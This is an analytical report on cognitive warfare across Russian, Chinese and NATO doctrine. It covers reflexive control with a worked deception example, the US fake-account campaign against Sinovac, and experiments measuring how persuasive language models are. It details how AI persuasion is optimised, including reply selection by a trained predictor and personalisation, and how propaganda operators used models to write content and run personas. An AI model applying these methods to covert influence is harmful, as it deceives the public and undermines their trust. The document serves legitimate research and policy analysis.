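### Reflexive control

Reflexive control is a theory of feeding an opponent chosen information so that he freely makes the decision the controller wants. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre developed the idea around 1963 or 1964. *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (Bugayova and Stepanenko, 2025) paraphrases his 1967 definition, under which one side in a conflict supplies the other with the grounds for its decisions. "Reflexive" refers to reflection. Each side's picture of the situation includes what it believes the other side is thinking, and the controller tries to alter the opponent's picture.

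According to Kolesnyk, the theory soon spread from academics to KGB officials, and Lefebvre recalled that the subject became secret after a 1968 report by an author named Panov. Kolesnyk describes a practical period from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, after which interest became more psychological and social. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Thomas (2004) compares the theory to what Americans call perception management and notes that it also has civilian uses.

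Reflexive control aims to lead an opponent to a particular decision. It can use true information to do this, whereas ordinary deception aims to make the opponent believe something false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A commander has one reserve force to defend a border. He puts the probability of an attack at 0.4 in the north and 0.6 in the south. He defends whichever side is more likely to be attacked, so his troops are in the south. The enemy plans to attack there and wants those troops to leave.

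The enemy therefore produces radio traffic of the kind an army makes before moving north. The commander thinks such traffic is three times as likely if the attack is northern, say 0.6 against 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives him:

P(north, given the traffic) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

The commander now thinks an attack in the north is more likely, so he moves his troops there, and the attack comes in the south. He chose to move them and calculated the odds correctly, but he was wrong about why the traffic existed.

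For this to work, the attacker needs to know the commander's initial estimate and how he weighs the possible losses. If the commander had started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same signal would have raised his estimate only to 0.43, and he would have kept his troops in the south. A commander who thought losing the south would be three times as bad as losing the north would keep them there even at 0.67, because a one-third chance of the worse loss would outweigh a two-thirds chance of the lesser one.

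The outcome also depends on how far the defender trusts the signal. If he starts with a 0.4 probability of a northern attack, he moves his troops only if he thinks the traffic is more than 1.5 times as likely under a northern attack as under a southern one. The signal can backfire if he suspects a trick. If he decides that the enemy would stage such traffic mainly to cover a southern attack, and reverses the two likelihoods, his estimate for the north falls to 0.18 and he becomes surer that the attack will come in the south. The attacker also has to get the signal to him early enough for the troops to move, but not so early that he has time to check it.

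According to Schumann's *Reflexive Games in Management* (2018), the general requirement is that the opponent's actions become transparent to us while ours remain obscure to him. An intelligence service might manage this with one general whose career it has studied for years. It's much harder with a whole population, whose members start from different beliefs and make decisions in different ways.

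Many Western accounts pass over this difficulty. Bugayova and Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, cite as an example Putin's 2021 claim that discussions of Ukraine joining NATO posed an imminent danger to Russia. Anyone who accepted the claim could conclude from it that the invasion was justified. This is a good example of a state promoting a false premise, but politicians everywhere promote premises, and the example doesn't depend on any model of how a particular opponent decides. A paper from the NATO Defense College uses reflexive control to help explain how Russia seized Crimea in 2014 without open war. The theory fits the West's hesitation then, but ordinary caution about fighting a nuclear power fits it too.

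### "Mental war" and the targeting of values

In 2021 Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to Russia's defence minister, popularised the phrase "mental war". He meant a Western campaign to change how Russians see themselves and their history, with effects that might take a generation to appear. The idea extends the psychological half of information confrontation from influencing particular decisions to changing the values behind them.

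Officers have developed similar ideas in *Military Thought*, a journal published under the Ministry of Defence. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva describes several articles from 2023 about a "mental sphere", where people form their values and a sense of belonging to a group. The articles treat common values as what lets a society mobilise in a crisis. People who no longer feel they belong to the same country are less likely to answer a call-up or accept hardship for one another. One article proposes teaching future officers to resist foreign psychological influence.

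Three serving officers wrote that the goal of cognitive warfare is "undermining trust in any social processes, phenomena, and state institutions". Varfolomeeva reads this as what Russia wants to do to its opponents. That may be right, but in the quoted passage the officers don't name who wages this kind of warfare, and Russian officers often write about what they think the West is doing to Russia. Chinese military authors often do the same.

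Another passage from the journal is harder to read as purely defensive. In Bugayova and Stepanenko's summary, Russian military scholars listed abilities that help a country influence world events, including spreading its own values, culture and language, holding back other countries' cultural expansion, and undermining those countries' "spiritual and moral foundations". Some Russian military writers went further and argued that all military activity, including combat, should aim at informational effects.

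Varfolomeeva calls the 2023 articles a "doctrinal pattern" because several authors return to the same framework. That repetition makes the articles better evidence than one officer's opinion, but they still aren't doctrine. The defensive part of their argument does have support in the 2014 Military Doctrine, which lists attempts to undermine historical and patriotic traditions as a military risk.

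It would also be very difficult to tell whether an attack on values had worked, because survey results would look much the same after a successful Russian campaign as after a domestic problem such as a housing shortage. Varfolomeeva thinks American civic identity is especially vulnerable because it depends on belief in a fair system, and she cites a 2025 Gallup finding that only 25% of Americans saw a good chance of improving their standard of living. But she accepts that the causes are mostly domestic.

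### Foreign AI models as a threat

A state that treats values as a military target may see a chatbot that millions consult about history and politics as a weapon. In 2024 Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, told an international forum that ChatGPT and the Russian model GigaChat represent "fundamentally divergent worldviews", with different understandings of good and evil. Chinese military writers had similar suspicions about the values in Western models, and the Russian government has since made policy based on this concern.

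In March 2026 Russia proposed restrictions on foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect traditional values. The Ministry of Digital Development also opened a consultation that month on a bill about domestic models, which reached parliament on June 25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The law is dated July 26. Kamusella writes that it creates legal categories for "sovereign" and "national" large models, connects AI policy to traditional values, and lets the government require the use of approved domestic models for some purposes. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* reports that the spring consultation draft also required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law.

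The Security Council has also been drafting a replacement for the 2016 Information Security Doctrine. dev.ua's *Russia considers email, smartphones, and satellite internet to be "security threats"* reports that the new edition treats these Western technologies as tools of destructive influence. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) adds that it would extend state oversight to AI. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the plans sound sinister, but the claim fits the laws Russia has passed openly.

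Protecting values is probably not the only motive. The 2016 doctrine criticises Russia's dependence on foreign electronics and software at length, and a rule that favours Russian models helps Russian companies whether or not ChatGPT harms its users' values. A government at war also has good reason to keep its officials from sending secrets to a foreign company's servers.

Russian operators still use foreign models despite these restrictions. The Rybar-linked user, for example, had ChatGPT write tweets. Varfolomeeva sees a single logic in keeping foreign models away from Russians while using them on foreigners. She compares it to Telegram, which Russia restricted at home while channels copying the state broadcaster RT continued to reach Europeans. The pattern is real, but an operator who wants fluent Spanish has an obvious reason to choose ChatGPT even without a national strategy.

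The Russian articles that Varfolomeeva and ISW cite are also much less specific about AI than the Chinese ones. They explain why a state would want to influence what foreigners value, but contain nothing like the six-stage process Chen's team described.

### One strategy, or many scattered texts

Bugayova and Stepanenko think all of this belongs to one coherent strategy. On their account, Russia is weak relative to its goals, which include controlling Ukraine and breaking NATO's unity, and it makes up the difference by persuading opponents to do less. If Western voters believe that a Russian victory is inevitable, they may stop paying for Ukraine's defence, and Russia gains something its army could not win. Military exercises, sabotage, diplomacy, exaggerated battlefield reports and lies all serve this purpose. The goals have stayed much the same throughout Putin's rule, so the campaigns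 are fairly predictable.

They conclude that the West should stop chasing individual falsehoods, ask which of its decisions Moscow is trying to influence, and reject the premise behind the campaign. This seems like good advice even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

Particular cases provide decent evidence of coordination. When Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Kherson in 2022, they seized the television tower and immediately began broadcasting Russian programmes. OSW's *The devil is in the details*, from a Polish government-funded think tank, argues that Russia had practised the kind of information warfare found in its 2014 Military Doctrine for years before publishing it. C2COE's *Information Operations in Russian Command and Control* (2026), from a NATO-accredited centre, judges that the Russian approach in the war in Ukraine stayed "structured, even if unevenly executed".

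The main objection is that Western analysts have wrongly assembled a grand Russian doctrine from scattered texts before. In February 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, published an article arguing that non-military means could now achieve more than weapons in many conflicts. He drew largely on the Arab Spring, which he took to show how the West fights. In 2014 the British scholar Mark Galeotti posted a translation on his blog, with his own commentary, and put the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" in the title because it was catchy. After Russia seized Crimea that year, journalists and officials began treating the article as the blueprint for the operation. Galeotti apologised in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 2018 and explained that no such doctrine existed.

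The episode shows how easily readers in Washington can mistake a Russian general's description of a Western threat for a Russian plan, though it doesn't show that Russia lacks a strategy. The 2023 article about undermining trust could be misread in the same way. Gerasimov's article is still used as a source. Vavríková relies on it, along with official texts from 2011 to 2021, and argues that Russian thinking has changed little since.

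Russia's published doctrines are not conclusive evidence of what it does or why. Russia Strategic Initiative's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022), written for American officials, notes that the Military Doctrine covers high-level concepts and that Russia had not signed a new one since 2014, though it had tested new ideas since. Kamusella warns that an operation can be consistent with the doctrine without having been ordered because of it.

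ISW's account is also hard to disprove, because under it Russia can drop a story and revive it decades later, and a campaign's effects can appear years afterward. Bugayova and Stepanenko report, for example, that the Kremlin invested in stories about Ukrainian separatism as early as 2004 and used them as a foundation for its operation in 2014. The Kremlin may have planned this, or officials in 2014 may have needed a story and picked an existing one. Bugayova and Stepanenko do accept that Russian campaigns regularly fail or backfire, as when Russia's denials of the massacre of civilians in Bucha did not prevent worldwide condemnation.

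On balance, the evidence supports a shared outlook much better than a single plan. Since 2000, official Russian documents have treated information as an area of constant struggle and foreign influence as a security threat. Agencies that accept those ideas could produce similar campaigns without coordination. Varfolomeeva herself leaves open whether the pattern comes from central direction. Orders, budgets or internal reports connecting the campaigns to one office would be much stronger evidence of central direction than another journal article.

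## NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept and American influence operations

NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept has more authority than most Chinese and Russian writing on the subject because the alliance has approved it, but it ranks below doctrine. It grew out of concern about what opponents were doing to NATO. It is less clear how far it also covers what NATO might do to opponents, because NATO's texts are inconsistent on this. The alliance relies on its members for most of the people who would do such work, and its most powerful member, the United States, has run its own covert influence operations.

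### How the Concept came about

In 2020 the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that prepares the alliance for future wars, began studying cognitive warfare and suggested that NATO recognise a "human domain". NATO plans operations in five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) and has not added a sixth. The NATO Chief Scientist's 2025 report treats cognition as something that activity in any of the five can affect.

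NATO gave the idea an official place in its 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept, which sets five long-term priorities for developing its forces, including "cognitive superiority" and "influence and power projection". Cognitive superiority meant understanding a situation and a potential opponent well enough to anticipate events and decide well. A commander could achieve that through good intelligence and clear thinking, without trying to influence anyone. Four years later, NATO put the same phrase at the centre of its definition of cognitive warfare.

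The Military Committee, NATO's highest military authority, ordered the work on the Concept. An exploratory version was originally due in 2023, and a final one was due for the Military Committee's approval in 2024, according to an article from the Joint Warfare Centre (2024), a NATO training centre in Norway. The work was apparently delayed. In July 2024 Allied Command Transformation (2024) announced that it was still developing the Concept, with contributions from more than 20 member countries.

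Krewson, the architect of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept, and Peter Clarke, a main author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, date the finished text to 2025. In *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), they call it "recently approved" but don't say who approved it. The Military Committee probably did, since it commissioned the text and was due to approve it.

Most public information about the final Concept comes from its definition and its architect's articles. *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (Krewson, 2025) describes the ideas behind it, which are that NATO should build cognitive warfare into doctrine, training and operational planning, fund influence capabilities and behavioural science, and get armed forces working with civilian institutions. Allied Command Transformation also promised war games, changes to defence planning and advice on the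 responsible use of AI.

NATO members may not do much of what the Concept calls for. According to Krewson and Clarke, they have not met most of the capability requirements NATO had already set for strategic communications. But the Concept has started to appear in NATO doctrine. The publication on psychological operations is the first in the strategic communications series to cite it by name.

### A definition that depends on purpose

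The 2023 version defined cognitive warfare as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting people's thinking. The 2025 version defines it as the fight for cognitive superiority. Krewson and Clarke insist on this difference, comparing cognitive warfare to submarine warfare, in which a torpedo is a tool and not the war itself. On this view, propaganda, disinformation and psychological operations are tools, as are bombs and blackouts when used mainly for their effect on the mind.

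One example is an air strike on a bridge. A commander may want to cut a supply route, and as a by-product, people nearby may conclude that their government can't protect them. If the commander instead picks the bridge because of what losing it will mean to those people, the same strike becomes part of cognitive warfare.

This definition makes sense for organising a military staff, but it is little help to a company deciding whether to answer a request, because it depends on the purpose of an action and a model provider usually sees only the action. Not all NATO institutions use it. *War is a mind game* (Havlik and Horáček, 2026), published by the NATO Defense College, defines cognitive warfare as the weaponisation of information, the narrower view that Krewson and Clarke reject.

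Some critics think NATO's concept of cognitive warfare is too broad. *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026) credits the political scientists Deppe and Schaal with the clearest version of this criticism. They argue that the term suffers from "conceptual stretching", meaning that it covers too many cases to distinguish them from anything else. If any activity that changes people's thinking for advantage counts as cognitive warfare, the term overlaps almost completely with information warfare and hybrid warfare (the combined use of military and non-military pressure, often short of open war).

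Deppe and Schaal also found that the 2023 version could be too narrow, because it lists so many methods and effects that hardly any real conflict would qualify if it had to show most of them. They suggested a shorter test, which is easier to apply, with three conditions: an attempt to affect cognition, a hostile contest between powers, and the use of technology to make the attempt possible or stronger. An operation that uses a language model to run fake accounts for a hostile state would pass, but a rumour spread by word of mouth would fail because it uses no technology. The 2025 definition doesn't mention technology.

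### One reply: define it by what is attacked

Korobeynikov and his co-authors accept the criticism but offer a different solution. Their paper comes from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), which NATO accredits but does not command, and the paper does not represent NATO's views. They argue that earlier definitions describe effects, attackers or technologies but do not explain why one society withstands an attack and another does not. They propose defining cognitive warfare as a deliberate attack on five structures that hold a society together. The examples in the table are invented.

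| Structure | What it covers | Example of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Shared ways of deciding what is true | Voters stop accepting any official count |
| Axiological | Which values come first | People can't agree whether safety or freedom matters more in an emergency |
| Identity | Who belongs to the group | Two regions begin to treat each other as foreign |
| Social | Trust in institutions and in other people | Residents ignore an evacuation order because they think officials are lying |
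| Teleological | A common idea of the future | No party can describe a future that the others would accept |

The paper models these structures as layers of one network. The same people and institutions appear in every layer, but different relationships connect them in each. A respected election commission, for example, helps people agree on facts and trust one another. If an attacker discredits it, the damage can spread from one layer to the others. Korobeynikov and colleagues call the end state "cognitive decoherence", in which courts, newspapers and parties may all still function but the society can no longer act as a whole.

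Under the model, open and closed states would fail in different ways. A closed state depends on one official version of events, so it is vulnerable to doubts it can't confirm or deny without admitting its control is incomplete. A democracy can tolerate many versions, but it needs people to keep trusting shared procedures and institutions.

The paper is most useful for its attention to the target. It cites evidence against the assumption, common in writing on cognitive warfare, that better technology brings better results. Reviews of research on social media have found that most users see a mixture of views, and that algorithmic filtering explains only a limited share of polarisation. These findings are a problem for the six-stage process described by Chen's team in China, which depends on recommendation systems gathering people into "information cocoons".

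The paper is less convincing in its strongest claim, that cognitive warfare is invisible by nature because people experience the changes in their thinking as their own. It concludes that the usual sequence of detecting an attack, identifying the attacker and responding doesn't apply. Although the effects may well be invisible, the operations can often be detected, because fake accounts leave records and AI companies have caught operators while they were still drafting. A defender can therefore shut down an operation without knowing whose mind it changed.

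The paper also doesn't fully answer the charge of stretching. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt judge also reduces trust in the courts, and differs from an attacker only in its purpose. The paper acknowledges that its model is abstract and that nobody has yet worked out how to measure a society's coherence or find the institutions that connect its layers. Until someone does, it will be hard to disprove a government's claim that a foreign enemy is causing trust to fall.

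### The Chief Scientist's research programme

The Chief Scientist's report summarises work by NATO's Science and Technology Organization and is not official NATO policy. It repeats the new definition, but its conclusion uses an older one, under which cognitive warfare exploits human thinking to disrupt or change decisions. Teaching soldiers to recognise a faked video counts as cognitive warfare under the new definition, but only as a response to it under the older one.

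Much of the report concerns military decisions. It uses the OODA loop, a four-step model of observing a situation, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Suppose a commander sees a column of trucks on a drone feed. A fake image could corrupt the observation. A false report that the trucks carry refugees would corrupt the orientation even if the image is real, and a flood of contradictory reports might delay the decision until the trucks had gone.

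A NATO team built the House Model to organise the research into seven areas of knowledge. Three are sciences: neuroscience, the behavioural sciences, and the study of societies and cultures. The other four are how people make sense of events, what effects an attacker wants, how the attacker works, and which technologies help. According to the report, both a "blue" team and a "red" team can use the model. In military exercises, these terms usually mean the defenders and the people playing the enemy. Sharing the model is sensible because defenders have to know how an attack works, but it also means that a project's use of the model isn't enough to tell whether the project is defensive.

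By April 2025 the organisation had set up 20 research activities on cognitive warfare, involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. Eleven of the activities were complete, and only six of the 20 are open to the public.

The report discusses how opponents can use AI to make deepfakes and spread material, how they can attack AI systems, and how NATO can use AI to improve its own judgement. It contains nothing as specific as the Chinese plan for user portraits and test messages.

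The project titles are more informative. One active project covers tools ranging from monitoring to "AI-based assistance and automation systems". A completed one set criteria for judging simulators of social media and information operations, and a further evaluation is planned. In roughly the same period, the Chinese military asked suppliers for models of how opinion spreads online. It isn't clear from the titles whether NATO's simulators would train staff to recognise a hostile campaign or let them rehearse one of their own.

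A 2025 article by Allied Command Transformation's concept developers in the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Three Swords* gives more attention to attacks on AI. It points out that commanders increasingly decide with the help of machines. An opponent can therefore mislead a commander directly or by feeding false data to the system that advises him. The risk is practical for NATO, which used the Maven Smart System, a command platform with AI-assisted tools, in exercises in 2025.

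NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has since opened an AI laboratory for research and experiments in cognitive and information warfare, according to HSToday's *NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence Launches New AI Laboratory*. Giordano directs a centre for future warfare at the US National Defense University, but his views are personal. He wants to go further and turn NATO's research into working capabilities. He lists ways AI can help an attacker, including dividing populations into small segments, adjusting stories in real time and inventing experts. He adds that similar methods can detect coordinated fake accounts. He also thinks the military could use AI offensively, to disrupt how opponents make sense of events.

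### "Defend against and conduct"

NATO usually presents its work on cognitive warfare as defence. Allied Command Transformation's 2024 announcement describes a concept to "combat disinformation" and defend against cognitive warfare. In Ukrinform's *Cognitive warfare plays crucial role in countering hybrid threats*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command, says that part of cognitive warfare is making member nations more resilient, so that their populations are not passive.

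In the foreword to the Chief Scientist's report, Steen Søndergaard, then NATO's chief scientist, wrote that it had never been more important to invest in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". He wrote that one reason to study human thinking was to "better predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". A few pages later, the report describes its studies as having a "purely defensive posture".

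Both statements can be true, since the studies may be defensive while NATO's leaders want more than defence. Other texts support that reading. The 2024 announcement refers to "proactively shaping the information environment", and in a foreword on the subject that NATO published in December 2025, Vandier asked, "Can we shape the perceived battlespace of our adversaries?" The public presentation seems more incomplete than false, in that it describes the part of the programme that voters are least likely to object to.

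Krewson and Clarke argue openly for offence, because anyone who rebuts a story has let the opponent choose the subject and the timing. They write that NATO shouldn't wait for a false story, just as it doesn't defend Baltic airspace by waiting for an intrusion. It should continuously put true information into an opponent's information space, so that the opponent has to spend time and money dealing with it. They want commanders to have standing authority to do this within limits that politicians set in advance, because each action short of war currently needs agreement among all the members.

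The main evidence is a comparison of two poisonings in Britain. After Alexander Litvinenko's murder in 2006, the intelligence stayed secret for nearly a decade, and the international response was weak. After the attack on Sergei Skripal in 2018, Britain quickly published intelligence blaming Russian military intelligence, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. Speed and openness probably helped, but Russia had seized Crimea between the two cases, so governments may also have needed less persuading the second time.

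They acknowledge that the wider evidence is weak. American and British intelligence disclosures before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not prevent it, and there is little research on influence operations of any kind. They conclude that NATO should aim to make an opponent's work harder and more expensive, and not expect to change many minds. That standard is easier to meet, but they do not measure the added difficulty or expense either.

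The most important objection is that NATO would become what it is fighting. Krewson and Clarke answer with two principles: NATO should not pose as someone else to people who are entitled to know who is speaking, and it should deceive only military opponents. They would also leave the defence of public opinion at home to civilian institutions and direct the military effort abroad. These are good rules, and they would make "narrative offence" very different from running fake accounts. The first principle leaves some room for argument about who is entitled to know that NATO is speaking, but the second is stricter and rules out deceiving foreign civilians altogether.

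### How the American military influences foreign audiences

The United States has long had forces for this kind of work. In 2010 the Pentagon renamed psychological operations "military information support operations" (MISO). These operations convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, reasoning and behaviour in ways that help the United States. A MISO team might drop leaflets telling enemy soldiers how to surrender, or ask villagers by radio to report roadside bombs. Such messages can be true and openly attributed to the United States.

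Public affairs officers inform the press and the public, including the American public, under the military's own name. Krewson and Clarke call truthfulness the entire basis of public affairs' value, because nobody can rebuild lost credibility fast enough to use it in a crisis. MISO, by contrast, exists to change behaviour, addresses only foreigners, and may hide who is speaking when separate legal rules allow it.

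In the best-known recent case, which Reuters reported in June 2024, the US military ran a secret campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic to discredit Chinese aid in the Philippines, including Sinovac, which became the first vaccine available there. Reuters identified at least 300 fake accounts on X posing as Filipinos. Most were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The campaign began in the spring of 2020, spread to other regions and ended in mid-2021. It exploited the fear among Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccine contained pork gelatin.

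A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters. The Pentagon defended it by saying that China had been spreading its own disinformation blaming the United States for the virus. That was true and helps explain the motive, but it doesn't explain why Filipino civilians deciding whether to be vaccinated were a suitable target. The United States has a treaty obligation to defend their country. The campaign would have broken both principles that Krewson and Clarke later proposed.

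In July 2024 Reuters reported on a Pentagon document addressed to the Philippine government and cited by a former Philippine official. The Pentagon admitted to sending messages that questioned the safety and effectiveness of Sinovac's vaccine, conceded "missteps", and assured the government that oversight had improved. Nobody has established how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. This would be very difficult to do, because many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scandal over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier.

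The operation predated the release of ChatGPT, and people could run it with ordinary fake accounts. A language model would mainly have saved labour by writing in Tagalog or Russian and keeping hundreds of personas consistent.

US Special Operations Command, which oversees much of the military's psychological operations force, has since shown interest in such tools. In October 2024 The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which the command's elite component sought technology for creating convincing fake online personas, with matching photographs, video and sound. In August 2025 it reported on a broader list of technologies that the command wanted for MISO, including systems of several AI agents that could gather material from the internet, assess a situation and respond with suitable messages. The stated aims were to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments".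 The command also wanted to simulate how audiences would react before sending messages.

A spokesman told The Intercept that humans would oversee these systems and that the operations do not target the American public. Neither assurance rules out a repeat of the Philippine campaign, which humans planned and aimed at a foreign audience.

The list closely resembles what Chinese military offices sought in 2023 and 2024: collection from across the internet, analysis of targets, artificial media and simulated audiences. It deserves the same caution as the Chinese notices, but it suggests that an American command and the Chinese military could use the same commercial model for nearly identical tasks. A provider that wanted to help only one of them would have to decide based on who was asking.

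## Which model abilities the doctrines assume, and what experiments show

Chinese, Russian and NATO writers all assume that someone can find out what an opponent believes and change it, but some give more detail than others. The table lists seven abilities that AI models might supply. "Stated" means that a writer says they want the ability, whether from people or machines. "Implied" means that a writer's plan would fail without it. "Threat" means that a writer attributes the ability only to opponents.

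| Ability | Chinese writing | Russian writing | NATO writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing in many languages | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| Synthetic images, audio and video | Stated | Absent | Stated (threat) |
| Profiling of groups and individuals | Stated | Implied | Stated (threat) |
| Tailored persuasion | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Many coordinated personas | Stated | Absent | Stated (threat) |
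| Measuring response and adjusting | Stated | Absent | Stated (threat) |
| Modelling an opponent's decisions | Implied | Stated | Stated |

Some of these marks are debatable. Most of NATO's threat entries rest on Giordano's personal views. Russia is marked "stated" for tailored persuasion because reflexive control fits information to a particular opponent, though Lefebvre did not have chatbots in mind. The Chinese column is the fullest mainly because Chinese researchers and procurement offices wrote about AI directly, and it is evidence of little beyond ambition.

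The table leaves out one NATO goal, improving "human and technological cognition". NATO's Chief Scientist lists it as one of three functions of cognitive warfare, along with weakening opponents' capabilities and recovering from attacks.

Persuasion is the ability with the best evidence by far. There is also some evidence on writing propaganda in bulk, adjusting messages to people's responses and running coordinated personas.

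### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the position again. Across 707 issues, participants' ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the effect was nearly 12 points.

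The models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than when participants only read a 200-word message the same models had written. This matters for influence operations because most of their output is posts and articles, which don't allow for conversation. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested the harder case of real candidates in real elections. Models argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, usually over three to five rounds of conversation. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. The effects were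 much larger in Canada (roughly 1,500 people) and Poland (roughly 2,100), at around 10 points among voters who favoured the other side. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

The effects in America were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. They were small compared with 9.4, but most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models are also more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, and that some models are more persuasive than others.

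### Personal details added little

Chen's team in Wuhan put a "user portrait" at the start of its six-stage process, on the theory that a message works better when it fits the person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising messages. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers trained models on personal data, including age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

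These participants had explained their own views in writing, so the models probably had more information about them than an operator could infer from someone's posts. The result therefore weakens the case for spending heavily on profiling to write better messages. It doesn't completely refute the Chinese theory, because Chen's team cared more about the target's mood at a given moment than about fixed traits, and the experiments didn't test mood. A model in conversation also adapts to what the person has just typed, even if it starts with no profile.

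Facts helped much more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

The models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to argue with information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining every feature that increased persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

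The evidence suggests that the models do not persuade people by lying to them. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of saying a lot very quickly. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in Lin's experiments, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

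The 2025 experiments came closest to testing "measuring response and adjusting". The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations, using the known shift in each person's opinion, to predict which reply would persuade best. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-weight models, but only about 0.6 for models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined. A small open-weight model, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

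That is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who relies on hosted providers to refuse harmful requests, since nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model. But the method needed tens of thousands of people to report their opinions honestly before and after. An operator usually has to judge by likes, shares and comments, some of which come from other fake accounts.

### Experts, petitions and donations

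*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared the persuasiveness of several leading models with that of ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human. AI was more persuasive than the ordinary people by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

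The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and writing speed, it performed the same as debaters who had since received coaching.

In a covert operation, a persona that claims to be a pensioner in Ohio can't plausibly answer every message with 300 words in under a second. An operator who wants to pass as human therefore gives up most of the advantage that AI had over champion debaters. AI is still cheaper than champion debaters, whom very few influence operations can hire.

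The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relationship with whether participants in this study felt that their partner had lied. Five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

An operation may aim to change people's actions as well as their opinions, for example by getting them to attend a protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

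The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing minds and the worst for getting people to sign, though it still worked. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because opinions moved mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

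If that holds up, profiling may be more useful than the personalisation result suggests. Knowing a stranger's politics barely helps a model word its argument, but it could help an operator find people who already agree and only need encouragement to act. The experiments assigned petitions to people at random, so they didn't test this directly.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

All of these experiments used paid volunteers. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a working operation instead. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with invented journalists, part of a Russian network. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. Around September 20 it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The date is fairly certain because the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake, including a note that an article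 favoured Republicans and Trump "in accordance with the provided context".

The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers rightly used the busier period before that drop as the baseline, which gives a smaller increase. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance.

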